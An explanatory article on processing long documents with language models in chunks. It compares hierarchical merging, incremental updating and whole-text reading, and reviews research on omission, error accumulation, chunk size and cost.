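# Chunking long documents for language models: effects on omission, coherence and thematic consistency

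## What does it mean to process a long document in chunks, and why is it done?

Chunking means splitting a long document into pieces, giving each piece to a language model separately, and combining the results. Researchers and companies use it to summarise books and reports, and to find recurring themes in material such as interview transcripts. The alternative is whole-text reading, in which the model gets the entire document at once. The two approaches can produce quite different outputs from the same model and document, because a model working on one piece has no access to the others unless someone arranges it.

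Language models take in text as tokens. A token can be a single character, a whole word or part of a long word. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a token in its Gemini models averages about four characters, so 100 tokens make roughly 60 to 80 English words. A call is one request to a model and its response, and the context window is the largest number of tokens the two can total. A chunk is a contiguous piece of the document that goes into one call.

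The running example here is a book of 190,000 tokens, or between 114,000 and 152,000 words. That is the average length of the 100 recent books used in *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), a study of machine-written summaries. Such a book makes 93 chunks of a few pages each if it is split every 2,048 tokens, but only three if it is split every 88,000.

### Where to cut

The simplest rule is to count tokens and cut whenever the count reaches the limit. These cuts regularly fall in the middle of a sentence, so Chang and colleagues ended each chunk at a sentence boundary. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried to cut at larger breaks, such as blank lines and chapter endings. A program can also compare neighbouring passages and cut where the vocabulary or meaning changes sharply, which suggests a shift of topic. Chunks cut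 by topic vary in length, and a passage on one topic must still be split if it exceeds the limit.

Many tools also offer overlap, where each chunk repeats the end of the previous one. With an overlap of 200 tokens, the example book gives 103 small chunks instead of 93, and the model reads about 20,000 tokens twice. Overlap helps with a conversation that crosses a chunk boundary, but not with a connection between chapter 2 and chapter 30.

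The size of the last chunk also matters. Two chunks of 88,000 tokens cover most of the book, leaving only 14,000 tokens, about 7% of the text, for the third. If every chunk gets a summary of the same length, that 7% supplies a third of the material for the merged summary. Wu and colleagues avoided this imbalance by splitting text into parts of similar length.

The exact position of the cuts can affect the output. In one book-summarization system, the chunking program took a random seed that shifted the boundaries slightly, and changing the seed alone produced significant variation in the finished summaries.

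### What the model has in front of it at each call

Suppose the example book is a novel. A letter appears in the fourth of the 93 small chunks, and in the eighty-eighth it turns out to be a forgery.

**Hierarchical merging** starts with a separate call to summarise each chunk. The call for chunk 4 contains the letter among a dozen other incidents, with no hint that it will matter, and the call for chunk 88 contains the exposure of a forgery without the letter. Later calls merge the summaries without seeing the original text, so they cannot restore the letter if the summary of chunk 4 left it out. If each of the 93 summaries runs to 200 tokens, together they take up 18,600 tokens, too many for the 8,000-token window GPT-4 had when Chang and colleagues wrote. A first round might therefore merge them in four batches of 23 or 24, and a final call would merge the four results, making 98 calls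 altogether.

Software libraries usually call this procedure map-reduce. *How to summarize text through parallelization*, a guide from the widely used library LangChain, demonstrates it on a blog post cut into 14 pieces of about 1,000 tokens. The program summarises each piece, then merges the summaries in batches until their total length falls below a set limit. In the demonstration, this takes two rounds, after which the program produces the final summary. The guide recommends the method especially where a piece can be understood without what precedes it, as in a collection of many short documents. In a novel, understanding a passage usually depends on what came before.

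Some methods reduce this isolation. Chang and colleagues added earlier merged summaries to the later merging calls as background, but each first-level call still contained only one chunk. Wu and colleagues supplied earlier summaries at every level, as many as would fit in the context window. A call for chunk 88 would then also contain summaries of the chunks just before it, but the window size limits how far back these summaries reach, so a letter from chunk 4 could easily be left out.

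**Incremental updating**, called "refine" in software libraries, goes through the chunks in order. The first call summarises chunk 1. The second contains that summary and chunk 2, and returns a revised summary covering both, and so on to the end of the book. The call for chunk 88 contains the exposure of the forgery and a running summary of everything before it. If the letter is still in that summary, the model can connect the two, but it could have dropped the letter in favour of newer material in any of the 83 updates before that call.

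When Chang and colleagues built the procedure, the models kept adding to the running summary and rarely removed anything, even when instructed to keep it short, so it exceeded its length limit. They needed a separate call to compress it. That call contains the running summary but no source text, so the model has to predict from an incomplete summary which details will matter later in the book.

**Whole-text reading** gives the model the entire document in one call. The letter, its exposure and everything in between are all in the input, so nothing is lost before the model begins to write, though the model may not make good use of all of it.

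Larger chunks fall between these cases. With three chunks of 88,000 tokens, hierarchical merging takes four calls and incremental updating takes three, plus any calls for compression. Far fewer connections cross a chunk boundary, but the one between the letter and its exposure still does, because the letter is in the first chunk and its exposure is in the third.

Retrieval also cuts documents into chunks, but it gives the model only the few that seem relevant to a question, whereas the procedures above process every chunk.

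### Most of the book has to go anyway

Chang and colleagues capped the final summary at 900 tokens in most of their experiments. Divided among 93 chunks, that is under ten tokens per chunk, or six or seven words for several pages of text. A summary made by reading the whole text at once also has only one token for every 211 in the book, so any method must leave out almost everything.

Splitting a document changes how much of it the model can use when deciding what to keep. In the hierarchical version sketched above, each chunk summary keeps 200 tokens out of 2,048, so nine-tenths of the book is dropped in calls that each contain about 1% of it. The merging calls then cut the remaining 18,600 tokens to 900, which is a proportionally larger reduction. At this stage the model can weigh one part of the book against another, but only using what survived the first cut. In incremental updating,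 the model can use the story so far but not what comes later, whereas in whole-text reading it has the ending available for every choice.

Four terms describe the resulting problems.

*Omission* is when the output lacks content that matters in the source, as when a summary of the novel explains the ending without mentioning the forged letter. A summary is much shorter than its source, so leaving something out is not a fault in itself. Wu and colleagues sensibly asked their human evaluators whether the summary omits anything more important than what it includes.

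*Early-segment dominance* means that the opening parts of a document influence the output more than their content warrants. For example, a summary of a novel might spend half its length on the heroine's childhood, even though the childhood fills only five of sixty chapters and has little bearing on the plot.

*Coherence* is how well the parts of an output connect and can be followed without the source. A summary lacks coherence if, for example, its last paragraph says that Marta confessed to the forgery but nothing earlier mentions her. Coherence is separate from faithfulness, which is whether the source supports the output. A summary that blames the wrong character for the forgery is unfaithful but can still be coherent.

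*Thematic consistency* means that a theme is recognised, named and given the same boundaries throughout the document. It fails when a model sorting interview transcripts files a complaint under "distrust of management" in one chunk and the same complaint under "poor communication" in another.

### Where the method comes from

People summarised long texts in parts well before language models could, and earlier software also used hierarchical methods. The current version goes back largely to Wu and colleagues, a team at OpenAI who fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further on a specific task) to summarise whole novels. GPT-3 had a context window of 2,048 tokens, so it could not have read a novel in one call, but the reason they gave for breaking up the task had more to do with people than with this limit.

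The team worked on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and wanted to know how humans can supervise a model on work that is too laborious to check. Book summaries are a good test case because a person has to read the book to judge one properly. The team estimated that collecting training data that way would cost more than 50 times as much per example. If the model summarises a page or two at a time, a person can check each summary in minutes, then check a summary of ten such summaries without reading the book. A reader who doubts a statement in the final version can also trace it back through the earlier summaries to the original passage.

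At the lowest level, each call summarised about 600 tokens of the book in at most 128 tokens. The next level joined 10 to 13 of those summaries and condensed them again, and this repeated until one summary remained. An average book had about 200 chunks at the lowest level. Human labellers wrote sample summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of the model's own summaries, and the team used reinforcement learning to train the model to produce the kind the labellers preferred. The same model was used at every level.

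The test used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, all too recent for GPT-3 to have seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The model matched human quality for about 5% of the books, or about two of the 40. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5. On average, the model's summaries were still significantly worse than the human ones, and they often read more like a list of events than an account of a story.

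Splitting the text directly caused some of the failures. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand. The model was given only a short passage and reported a marriage proposal, though the chapter makes clear that she is being asked to dance. Wu and colleagues also worried about material that no chunk summary would include, such as a resentment that builds through many small details, each too minor to mention on its own.

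The checking also had a gap, because during training labellers judged each summary against the text the model had been given for that step, which at the higher levels meant other summaries. A labeller checking the merge above the *Pride and Prejudice* passage would have had no reason to question the proposal. This arrangement made supervision practical, but nobody in the training loop compared the upper levels with the book. The authors knew this and would have liked labellers to consult the original text, but decided against it because context windows were short at the time and it would have added complexity.

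### Why people still do it

The original technical obstacle has mostly gone. Anthropic's *Models overview* (November 2026 version) lists a window of one million tokens for all four current Claude models, including the cheapest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 1,050,000 tokens for that model. Levytam (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon for Faster Coding and Analysis* that Google's newest release also has a million-token window. Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 26B A4B* lists 256,000 tokens for that model, a small one with downloadable weights, and even this window is large enough for the example book.

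| Model | Context window (tokens) | Price per million input tokens | Reading the example book once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 | $10 | $1.90 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,000,000 | $8 | $1.52 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,000,000 | $4 | $0.76 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1,000,000 | $3 | $0.57 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1,000,000 | from $0.10 | from $0.02 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 256,000 | $0.09 | $0.02 |

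Cost is a weaker reason for chunking than it sounds, though people tend to give it first. The model still has to read all the source text, and it also has to write intermediate summaries, at the higher output price, and then read them. At Fable 5.2's rates of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, producing a 900-token summary of the example book costs about $1.56 if the model reads the whole text at once. The hierarchical version, with 98 calls, costs about $2.62. Incremental updating, with 93 steps, costs around $5.50 if each step rewrites a full 900-token summary. These figures exclude instructions, compression calls and any reasoning tokens.

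Asking repeated questions about the same book used to be another reason to chunk it, but providers now store text that a model has already processed and charge little to reuse it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $0.20 per million tokens for this, or about four cents for the whole book.

Chunking saves money when the price per token rises with prompt length. OpenAI charges double the input rate for the full request once a GPT-6 Astra prompt passes 272,000 tokens, so 500,000 tokens cost $10 in one prompt and $5 in two equal ones. Switching to a cheaper model saves more. If that model handles 2,000 tokens well but 200,000 badly, splitting the text makes it usable, and the bill falls from dollars to cents.

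Speed is a better argument for chunking, at least with hierarchical merging. All 93 chunk calls can run at the same time, so the process takes roughly as long as one short call plus the merging rounds. Incremental updating is not faster in this way, because each step depends on the result of the previous one.

Models run on personal computers often run out of memory long before they reach their advertised window. In *20 posts tagged “long-context”*, the developer Simon Willison describes testing a small Qwen model built for a million tokens in January 2025. Its makers said the full window needed at least 120 gigabytes of memory. Willison gave it a codebase of about 63,000 tokens, and the answer seemed to describe only the last file. The software running the model had a default limit of 2,048 tokens and had processed nothing beyond that. When Willison raised the limit to 80,000, a computer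 with 64 gigabytes of memory, much of it already in use, ran short. Hardware and models have changed since then, but the silent cut-off still matters because nothing in the output shows that most of the document is missing.

Some collections are longer than any of these windows. Ten books of the example's length come to 1.9 million tokens. The usable space can also be smaller than the window's stated size. GPT-6 Astra accepts at most 922,000 tokens of input, which is enough for four such books but not quite five.

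Output is also limited, to 128,000 tokens per response for GPT-6 Astra and the current Claude models. A 900-token summary is far below this limit. But a researcher who wants every passage in a large set of interviews labelled and quoted can reach it quickly, and then has to divide the work even if the model could read all the interviews in one call.

A model may also read a text unreliably even when it fits in the context window. *Context windows*, part of Anthropic's guidance for developers, warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens grows. For a long enough document, the choice may therefore be between processing it whole with a model that loses track of parts of it and chunking it so that the model never sees the full text at once.

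## Where do errors enter when a text is split and merged?

Suppose a chunked summary of the example novel never mentions the forged letter. The call for chunk 4 may have dropped it because nothing in those pages marks it as important, or because the model misread pages that did. The letter may also have been in the chunk's summary and then been dropped by a merging call. The finished summary looks the same in each case, but the fixes differ. A better model may avoid the misreading, but it cannot use a clue that is missing from its chunk.

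Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, sort these losses into three types. Task noise comes from cross-chunk dependency, where one chunk cannot be understood or weighed correctly without another. Model noise comes from errors in reading the text, which tend to increase with its length. Aggregator noise comes from imperfect merging. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LLM×MapReduce*, had distinguished two problems, chunks that depend on each other and chunks that give conflicting answers, and designed a merging method for both.

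Xu and colleagues tested hierarchical merging with a single merging round. A "planner" call first writes instructions for the other calls. "Worker" calls then process one chunk each, and a "manager" call merges their outputs.

### Putting numbers on the losses

The framework expresses each loss as a fidelity, a ratio between 0 and 1 that gives the share of quality left after that kind of error. Four scores make the ratios concrete:

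- A is the score of the best possible output from someone who has the whole text.
- B is the score if perfect readers take one chunk each and pass on whatever is most useful, and a perfect editor combines it.
- C is the score if the readers are still perfect but follow the system's actual instructions, and the actual merging call combines their outputs.
- D is the score of the real system, where the model also reads the chunks.

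| Ratio | Definition | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Task fidelity (T) | B ÷ A | Connections that cross chunk boundaries |
| Aggregator fidelity (G) | C ÷ B | Poor instructions or poor merging |
| Model fidelity (M) | D ÷ C | Errors in reading the chunks |

Multiplying the ratios cancels B and C and leaves D ÷ A, the fidelity of the whole system. If T is 0.95 and G and M are both 0.90, the result is about 0.77. The system has then lost almost a quarter of the attainable quality, even though each ratio is at least 0.90. A flawless reader would raise the result only to 0.855, because the other two losses would remain.

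Negative logarithms turn the product into a sum:

−log(T × G × M) = −log T − log G − log M

In the example the losses are about 0.05, 0.105 and 0.105, which add up to 0.26. Merging and reading each account for about 40% of the total, and the split itself for the other 20%. (In a 2025 version of the paper, Xu and colleagues added error terms directly instead of multiplying ratios.)

The weak point is that nobody can observe B or C, because that would require a perfect reader of chunk 4. The experiments therefore had to estimate the ratios indirectly.

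### What a chunk is told to pass on

Some losses come from the instruction given to the workers, not from the text or the model's reading of it. For example, suppose a list of six numbers is split into two chunks, {3, 9, 14} and {5, 6, 7}, and the task is to find the second-smallest number in the whole list, which is 5. The obvious instruction is to ask each worker for the second-smallest number in its chunk. The workers correctly return 9 and 6, but no manager can recover the 5 from those two numbers. If the instruction asks for the two smallest numbers instead, one worker returns 3 and 9, the other returns 5 and 6, and the manager can pick out the 5.

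*Plan, divide, and conquer* (2026), a blog post by Together AI, where five of the paper's eight authors work, uses the same task to illustrate aggregator noise. The label is slightly misleading, since the error comes from the instructions given to the workers, not from the merging call.

The repair requires each worker to return more for some questions than for others. To find the tenth-smallest number, each worker has to return its ten smallest. To find the median of a long list, each worker would have to return its entire chunk, so splitting the list would achieve nothing.

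Merging can also introduce counting errors. If one chunk of interview transcripts contains 40 people who complain about management and the next contains 30, the total could be anything from 40 to 70, because some people may appear in both. To avoid this, each segment has to pass on who it counted as well as how many. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this kind of problem with a two-kilobyte record that registers each identity once, however often it recurs. The record is approximate, with an average error of 1.6% in a test on a million entries. Merging added no further error, since combining records from as many as 256 segments gave exactly the same estimate as a single pass over the data.

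So for some tasks, we can work out in advance what each chunk must pass on, but we can't do this for a summary of a novel. The worker on chunk 4 cannot identify a letter that only a later chunk reveals to be forged. An instruction to keep all letters, promises and unexplained events might preserve the letter, but it would make the chunk summaries longer and give the manager more to read and discard.

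### Why long texts should favour splitting

Xu and colleagues' main theoretical result is that splitting beats a single call once a text is long enough. The result assumes that the log-loss of a single call grows faster than linearly, so that doubling the text more than doubles the loss. It also assumes that each additional chunk adds no more than a fixed amount of loss, so the split system's total loss grows at most linearly with the number of chunks. The single call's loss therefore eventually exceeds the split system's.

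As a made-up example, suppose a single call has a log-loss of L² ÷ 20,000, where L is the length in thousands of tokens. Suppose also that the split system uses chunks of 10,000 tokens and has a log-loss of 0.03 per chunk, of which 0.005 comes from reading the chunk and 0.025 from splitting and merging.

| Length (tokens) | Single call: loss | Single call: fidelity | Split: loss | Split: fidelity |
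|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0.045 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 60,000 | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| 120,000 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| 190,000 | 1.81 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | about 0 | 3 | 0.05 |

The lines cross at 60,000 tokens. For the example book, at 190,000 tokens, splitting is much better. It is also better at a million tokens, but with a fidelity of 0.05 the output would be useless. Fidelity falls exponentially when log-loss grows linearly, so the proposition only establishes that the split system degrades more slowly.

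Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, reach the same conclusion for work passed along a chain of model calls, as in incremental updating. In their model, a task succeeds only if every step does, and each handoff between calls slightly lowers the chance of success. If each handoff adds 0.02 in log-loss, the 92 handoffs needed to get through the example book in small chunks leave a success rate of at most 16%, even if the model reads everything perfectly. A chain of a million steps would need a loss per handoff of about one in a million or less. People have managed chains of that length on puzzles, where each call can pass on the complete state of the game, but a running summary of a novel is far from a complete record of it.

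This is probably too pessimistic for summaries. A summary that garbles one minor chapter is only a little worse, and many tasks depend on only a few of the chunks. In Xu and colleagues' number-finding task, Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, was right 63% of the time on lists of 1,000 tokens. With 128 such chunks, the system was right 47% of the time. It would almost never have found the answer if every chunk had to succeed independently, but presumably only the chunks with the most extreme numbers mattered.

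The loss per chunk can also grow with the number of chunks instead of staying fixed. Three chunks form three pairs and 93 chunks form 4,278, and in a tightly plotted novel any of those pairs might have a clue in one chunk and its explanation in the other. More chunks also mean a longer input for the merging call. With enough of them, the summaries themselves become a long text, which brings back the problem that splitting was meant to solve. Merging in several rounds keeps each call short, but information can be lost in every round.

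### Does the loss of a single call really grow faster than linearly?

In the 2025 version, Xu and colleagues defend this assumption by ruling out the alternatives, but their argument is not very convincing. They reject slower-than-linear growth because performance visibly declines on longer inputs, but it would also decline if the loss grew slowly. They reject linear growth because it would make splitting pointless, whereas splitting clearly helped in a lookup task. This argument is better, provided that splitting and merging cause no loss in that task and that losses add up across chunks as in their model. They also report that the benefit kept increasing as they cut the text more finely, but their scores for Llama 70B do not show this. The model scored 0.15 in one call, 0.91 with chunks of 64,000 tokens and 1.00 with chunks of 32,000, which left no room for improvement with smaller chunks.

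The measurements of single calls at different lengths are more useful. The lookup task gives the model a long list of random keys and values and asks for the value that belongs to one key. The number-finding task asks for, say, the fifth-largest integer in a long list. Accuracy in one call was as follows:

| Task | Model | 1K tokens | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | GPT-4o | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
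| Lookup | GPT-4o mini | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Lookup | Llama 70B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Lookup | Llama 3B | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Number-finding | GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Number-finding | GPT-4o mini | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Number-finding | Llama 70B | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.09 |

If we treat accuracy as a proxy for fidelity, the weaker models' lookup scores fit the assumption well. Llama 70B's log-loss rises about twentyfold between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. For Llama 3B, the smallest model tested, log-loss more than triples each time the input length doubles between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens.

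GPT-4o does not fit this pattern. Its lookup loss is zero at every length, so splitting cannot improve it. On number-finding, its log-loss rises from 0.40 at 1,000 tokens to 0.62 at 64,000 and 1.11 at 128,000, which is slower than linear throughout. But if the initial 0.40 is subtracted as the difficulty of the task itself, the remainder more than triples in the last doubling. Either way, performance declines faster near the end of the range, and the proposition concerns sufficiently great lengths. All five models in the study date from 2024, and the crossing point depends on the model, so a threshold measured on Llama 70B is a poor guide to where a current model with a million-token window would start to fail.

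There is a more principled reason to expect fast growth in some tasks. Anchan and Sen consider an agent that reconciles a ledger one transaction at a time, keeping all its earlier work in the context window. If the loss at each step rises in proportion to the text carried so far, the losses add up like 1 + 2 + 3 and so on, so the total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Starting afresh at regular intervals makes the total grow linearly. With their illustrative settings, a chain of fresh agents does better than a single agent only beyond 21 transactions. If the loss per step does not rise with context, splitting never does better at any length. They tested the idea on a ledger task with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. From separate measurements of the model's decline and the loss from handoffs, they estimated the crossover at 10 steps. The split system did better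 at 20, 50 and 100 steps, but they ran nothing shorter, so the crossover itself is untested. The argument may also not apply to writing a summary in one call, which is not obviously a chain of steps that must all succeed.

Other models of the decline imply no crossover at all. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) offers a deliberately crude one, in which the relevant passage gets attention in proportion to its share of the text. If the answer requires k such passages, success falls as the k-th power of that share. Each doubling of the length then adds the same amount to the log-loss, so the log-loss grows much more slowly than the length. Under this model, a split system with a steady loss per chunk would eventually do worse than a single call.

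It is also unclear how much model noise is due to length itself. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) examines prompts that contain many separate items to process. Padding each item with seven copies of "The grass is green" had little effect on performance, which suggests that length alone does not explain why models do worse with more items. Seven short sentences are mild padding, but the distinction between length and number of items matters for chunking, because a 300-page novel with one plot and a 300-page file of unrelated complaints may not be equally hard to read.

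How much the error rate rises with text length also depends on what counts as an error. Anchan and Sen collected a thousand responses from gpt-oss-20b, giving it the same arithmetic problems after irrelevant prose that ranged from almost nothing to about 63,000 tokens. The rate of wrong answers rose only from 5.5% to 6%. But the share of responses missing the answer line requested in the instructions at the top rose from zero to 25.5%, and most of those responses still gave the correct number. Similarly, a model used to code interviews could stop following an instruction such as "quote every passage you label" while still understanding the interviews. Repeating the instruction next to the question may be a simpler remedy than splitting the text, though Anchan and Sen did not test it.

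### Which tasks survived splitting

Xu and colleagues then ran six tasks on inputs of 128,000 tokens and varied the chunk size from 1,000 to 64,000. Besides lookup and number-finding, there were open questions about a text, multiple-choice questions, summaries, and a task in which the model had to name a masked speaker in a script. The other models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3B and Qwen2.5 72B, an open model from Alibaba. Llama 70B's results show the main patterns:

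| Task | Measure | 1K chunks | Best result (chunk size) | 64K chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | accuracy | 0.99 | 1.00 (16K and 32K) | 0.91 |
| Number-finding | accuracy | 0.47 | 0.57 (16K) | 0.39 |
| Open questions | F1 | 0.44 | 0.63 (16K) | 0.41 |
| Multiple choice | accuracy | 0.15 | 0.46 (4K) | 0.31 |
| Summaries | ROUGE | 0.16 | 0.28 (8K) | 0.21 |
| Masked speaker | accuracy | 0.04 | 0.17 (64K) | 0.17 |

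F1 and ROUGE both compare the words of an output with those of a reference answer, so scores are only comparable within a row.

The paper sorts the tasks into three regimes. In lookup, both task noise and model noise are small, and chunk size hardly matters. In number-finding, both kinds of question answering, and summarisation, model noise dominates, so splitting helps. In the masked-speaker task, task noise dominates and splitting hurts.

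The strongest result is in finding a number in a list, where the weaker Llama 70B, working in chunks of 16,000 tokens, scored 0.57, against 0.33 for the stronger GPT-4o with the whole list in one call. Llama scored only 0.09 in one call. However, a few lines of ordinary code would find the number every time. For question answering and summaries, systems that split the text reportedly matched or beat the best single call.

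The summary results call for more caution. GPT-4 Turbo, tested separately, had a ROUGE score of 0.092 with 16,000-token chunks and 0.074 when it read 128,000 tokens at a time, so the chunked summaries shared more wording with the reference summary. But a summary can share that wording and still leave out the forged letter or present events in a confusing order. A good summary can also score low because it uses different words. These scores are therefore weak evidence about omission and almost no evidence about coherence.

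The experiments also did not measure the three kinds of noise directly. Xu and colleagues estimated model noise from the gap between a good chunk size and a bad one, and task noise by adding up the differences between the split output and the single-call output as the number of chunks increased. Both measures mix the causes together. Llama's score on open questions rises from 0.44 with the smallest chunks to 0.63 with chunks of 16,000 tokens. Reading errors can hardly explain this, because smaller chunks should be easier to read. More likely, small chunks cut more of the connections that the questions depend on, which is task noise but would be counted as model noise. The task noise measure also includes differences in either direction, so a large improvement from splitting can be counted as harm.

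The regimes are best read as descriptions of the curves, and even then some of the curves are irregular. On the multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 0.25, Llama 70B scored 0.46 with chunks of 4,000 tokens, 0.33 with 8,000 and 0.26 with 16,000, while Qwen did best with 8,000. A smooth trade-off between two kinds of noise would not produce this pattern, which may be partly due to having too few questions.

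### The masked speaker

The task that was hard to split gives the model a long script with one character's name hidden and asks who the character is. The evidence is spread out. In one scene the masked character quarrels with a brother, and a hundred pages later somebody mentions whose brother he is. When these passages go to different workers, neither can identify the character, because the quarrel doesn't reveal the name and nothing in the later chunk shows that the remark matters. The manager then receives guesses, mostly of characters who happened to appear in the workers' chunks.

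Llama 70B's score rose from 0.04 to 0.17 as chunks grew from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini's stayed between 0.12 and 0.18. With scores this low, some of the failure may be due to the task being too hard for these models. Still, Llama's scores rose as each worker received more of the script, as one would expect if the missing connections caused the errors. Together AI, which has a commercial interest in cheap models doing well, also advises a single call for tasks like this. In *Lost in Decomposition*, Guo, Su and colleagues likewise found that methods that split long texts work better on some datasets than others, and they relate the differences to how strongly parts of the context depend on each other.

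### What the planner, overlap and chunk size changed

The planner, Qwen 72B, received the original prompt and an explanation that the input would be split, then wrote one prompt for the workers and another for the manager. It could then revise its prompts using cases the system got wrong, and did so once in the experiments. For summaries, the hand-written prompt instructed workers to read some paragraphs and summarise them. The planner's worker prompt explained that the text was one part of a book and instructed workers to bring out its key points and themes. Its manager prompt instructed the manager to produce a coherent summary of the whole.

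The planner's prompts did noticeably better than hand-written ones on number-finding and multiple-choice tasks. The paper attributes the gap to aggregator noise, but the planner rewrote the workers' instructions as well as the manager's, so the result does not isolate the effect of merging.

Planners can also introduce errors. In one published example, the task was a multiple-choice question about how people plan to dress for a graduation. The planner told each worker to concentrate on one of the four options but did not say which, so several workers could pick the same option and ignore evidence for the others. The planner then asked the manager for an overview of trends, when the task was to choose a letter.

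Overlap between chunks did little to improve scores. Xu and colleagues repeated four tasks with Llama 70B, letting neighbouring chunks share 1,000 tokens. With chunks of 16,000 tokens, the summary score rose from 0.24 to 0.25, but the score on open questions fell from 0.63 to 0.54. With chunks of 4,000 tokens, the summary score fell from 0.23 to 0.19. The masked-speaker score did not change at either size.

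Choosing the chunk size made much more difference, and it took only a few documents. For open questions and summaries, every size was tried with three models on three, five or ten randomly selected samples, and the winner was compared with the best size on the full set. Across these six cases, the chosen size matched the best score once with three samples, four times with five and five times with ten. The one miss with ten samples was trivial, a ROUGE score of 0.14 instead of 0.15. Each count comes from a single random draw, so another five documents might do better or worse. But there is little alternative to such a search, because the best size differs between models. For summaries it was 8,000 tokens for Llama 70B and 4,000 for Qwen, while GPT-4o mini did equally well with 4,000 and 16,000.

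## What content do chunked summaries leave out?

A summary can omit an important event because the word limit left no room for it, or because the model processed the event without the context that showed its importance. Raising the word limit fixes the lack of room but may not fix the missing context, which results from splitting the document.

### What any short summary must drop

In *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization*, Gong, Sur and colleagues (2026) offer a way to calculate how much a summary of a given length must leave out. They had a model write questions about a text, then counted how many a summary left unanswered. Each question depends on a fact that takes a certain number of words to state, so the summary's length limits how many questions it can answer. Suppose five facts take 5, 8, 10, 12 and 25 words. A 25-word summary can fit at most three of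 them (5 + 8 + 10 = 23), so it must leave at least two questions unanswered. If it leaves three unanswered, one of those omissions was avoidable.

This minimum assumes that the summary includes the shortest facts first, however trivial. Gong and colleagues reduce the problem by also scoring main points and finer details separately.

The experiment used passages of about 5,000 tokens. In summaries of under 300 words, small models such as GPT-5 nano did about as well as larger ones. Beyond about 500 words, extra length did little to improve the small models' summaries. A tight length limit can therefore hide differences in ability between models. A 300-word summary is roughly a twelfth as long as such a passage, while a 900-token summary of the example book is 1/211 as long as the book. If the pattern carries over to books, differences between chunking methods may be hard to see in summaries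 this short.

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, tested heavier compression by having Claude reduce a plain list of 2,000 facts about drugs from 111,000 characters to 3,000. They then asked it about individual facts. Claude answered 40% of the questions correctly and replied to the rest that it lacked the information. Even 40% seems too high, because at the original average of about 55 characters per fact, 3,000 characters hold only 54 facts, under 3% of the list. The questions may have happened to favour facts that the summary kept.

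### What splitting adds

Suppose chunk 3 of the example novel mentions in half a sentence that the heroine's uncle is left-handed, and in chunk 80 this clears him of murder. The model has 200 tokens to summarize chunk 3, which also includes a wedding and a quarrel over a will. It sensibly drops the remark about the uncle, because hardly any such details ever matter. As with the forged letter, no later merge can recover it. The final summary may include the fact that the uncle goes free but not the reason.

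Longer chunk summaries might only postpone the loss. In the four-batch scheme described earlier, chunks 3 and 80 fall into different batches, so their contents come together only in the final call. The call that merges the first batch would also have to keep the remark, with no sign that it matters.

Writers often repeat an earlier detail when it becomes important, though. If a lawyer in chunk 80 reminds the jury that the uncle is left-handed, the summary of that chunk can include both the clue and its consequence. Splitting does the most damage when a later passage relies on the reader to remember the detail.

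None of the book studies below makes the comparison needed to show that splitting caused an omission. That comparison requires giving the same model the whole book, with the same limit on summary length, and checking whether the missing content appears. It also requires several chunked and several whole-book summaries, since two runs of the same procedure can differ.

### How losses build up over several rounds

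Suppose each round of summarising has a 90% chance of keeping a given fact, independently of the other rounds. The chance that the fact survives three rounds is 0.9³, or about 73%. If the system merges summaries in pairs, the example book's 93 chunks need seven merging rounds after the first summaries. That makes eight rounds in total, and the chance falls to 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

In practice, some facts are more likely to survive summarization than others. Suppose half of them are prominent and survive each round with probability 0.99, while the other half are obscure and survive with probability 0.81. The average for one round is still 0.9. After eight rounds, 92% of the prominent facts remain but only 19% of the obscure ones, or about 55% overall. That is more than the 43% that would remain if every fact survived each round with probability 0.9, but the uncle's left-handedness is an obscure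 fact, so its chance of surviving is only 19%.

Zahn and Chana measured this kind of loss by putting 20 project rules, such as a ban on a particular piece of software, in a simulated conversation of 88 turns and having a model summarise it repeatedly. On average over five runs, 91% of the rules survived one round, 62% survived two and 46% survived three. The first figure is close to the 0.9 in the example, but the third is far below 0.73. But the text also shrank, from a ninth of its original length after one round to a thirty-first after three, so a single summary of the same final length might have lost many of the same rules. Zahn and Chana use the result to argue for their own storage system.

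*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents that periodically replace their history with a summary as they work through a long task. The paper likens this to updating a book summary incrementally. Each task came with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist.

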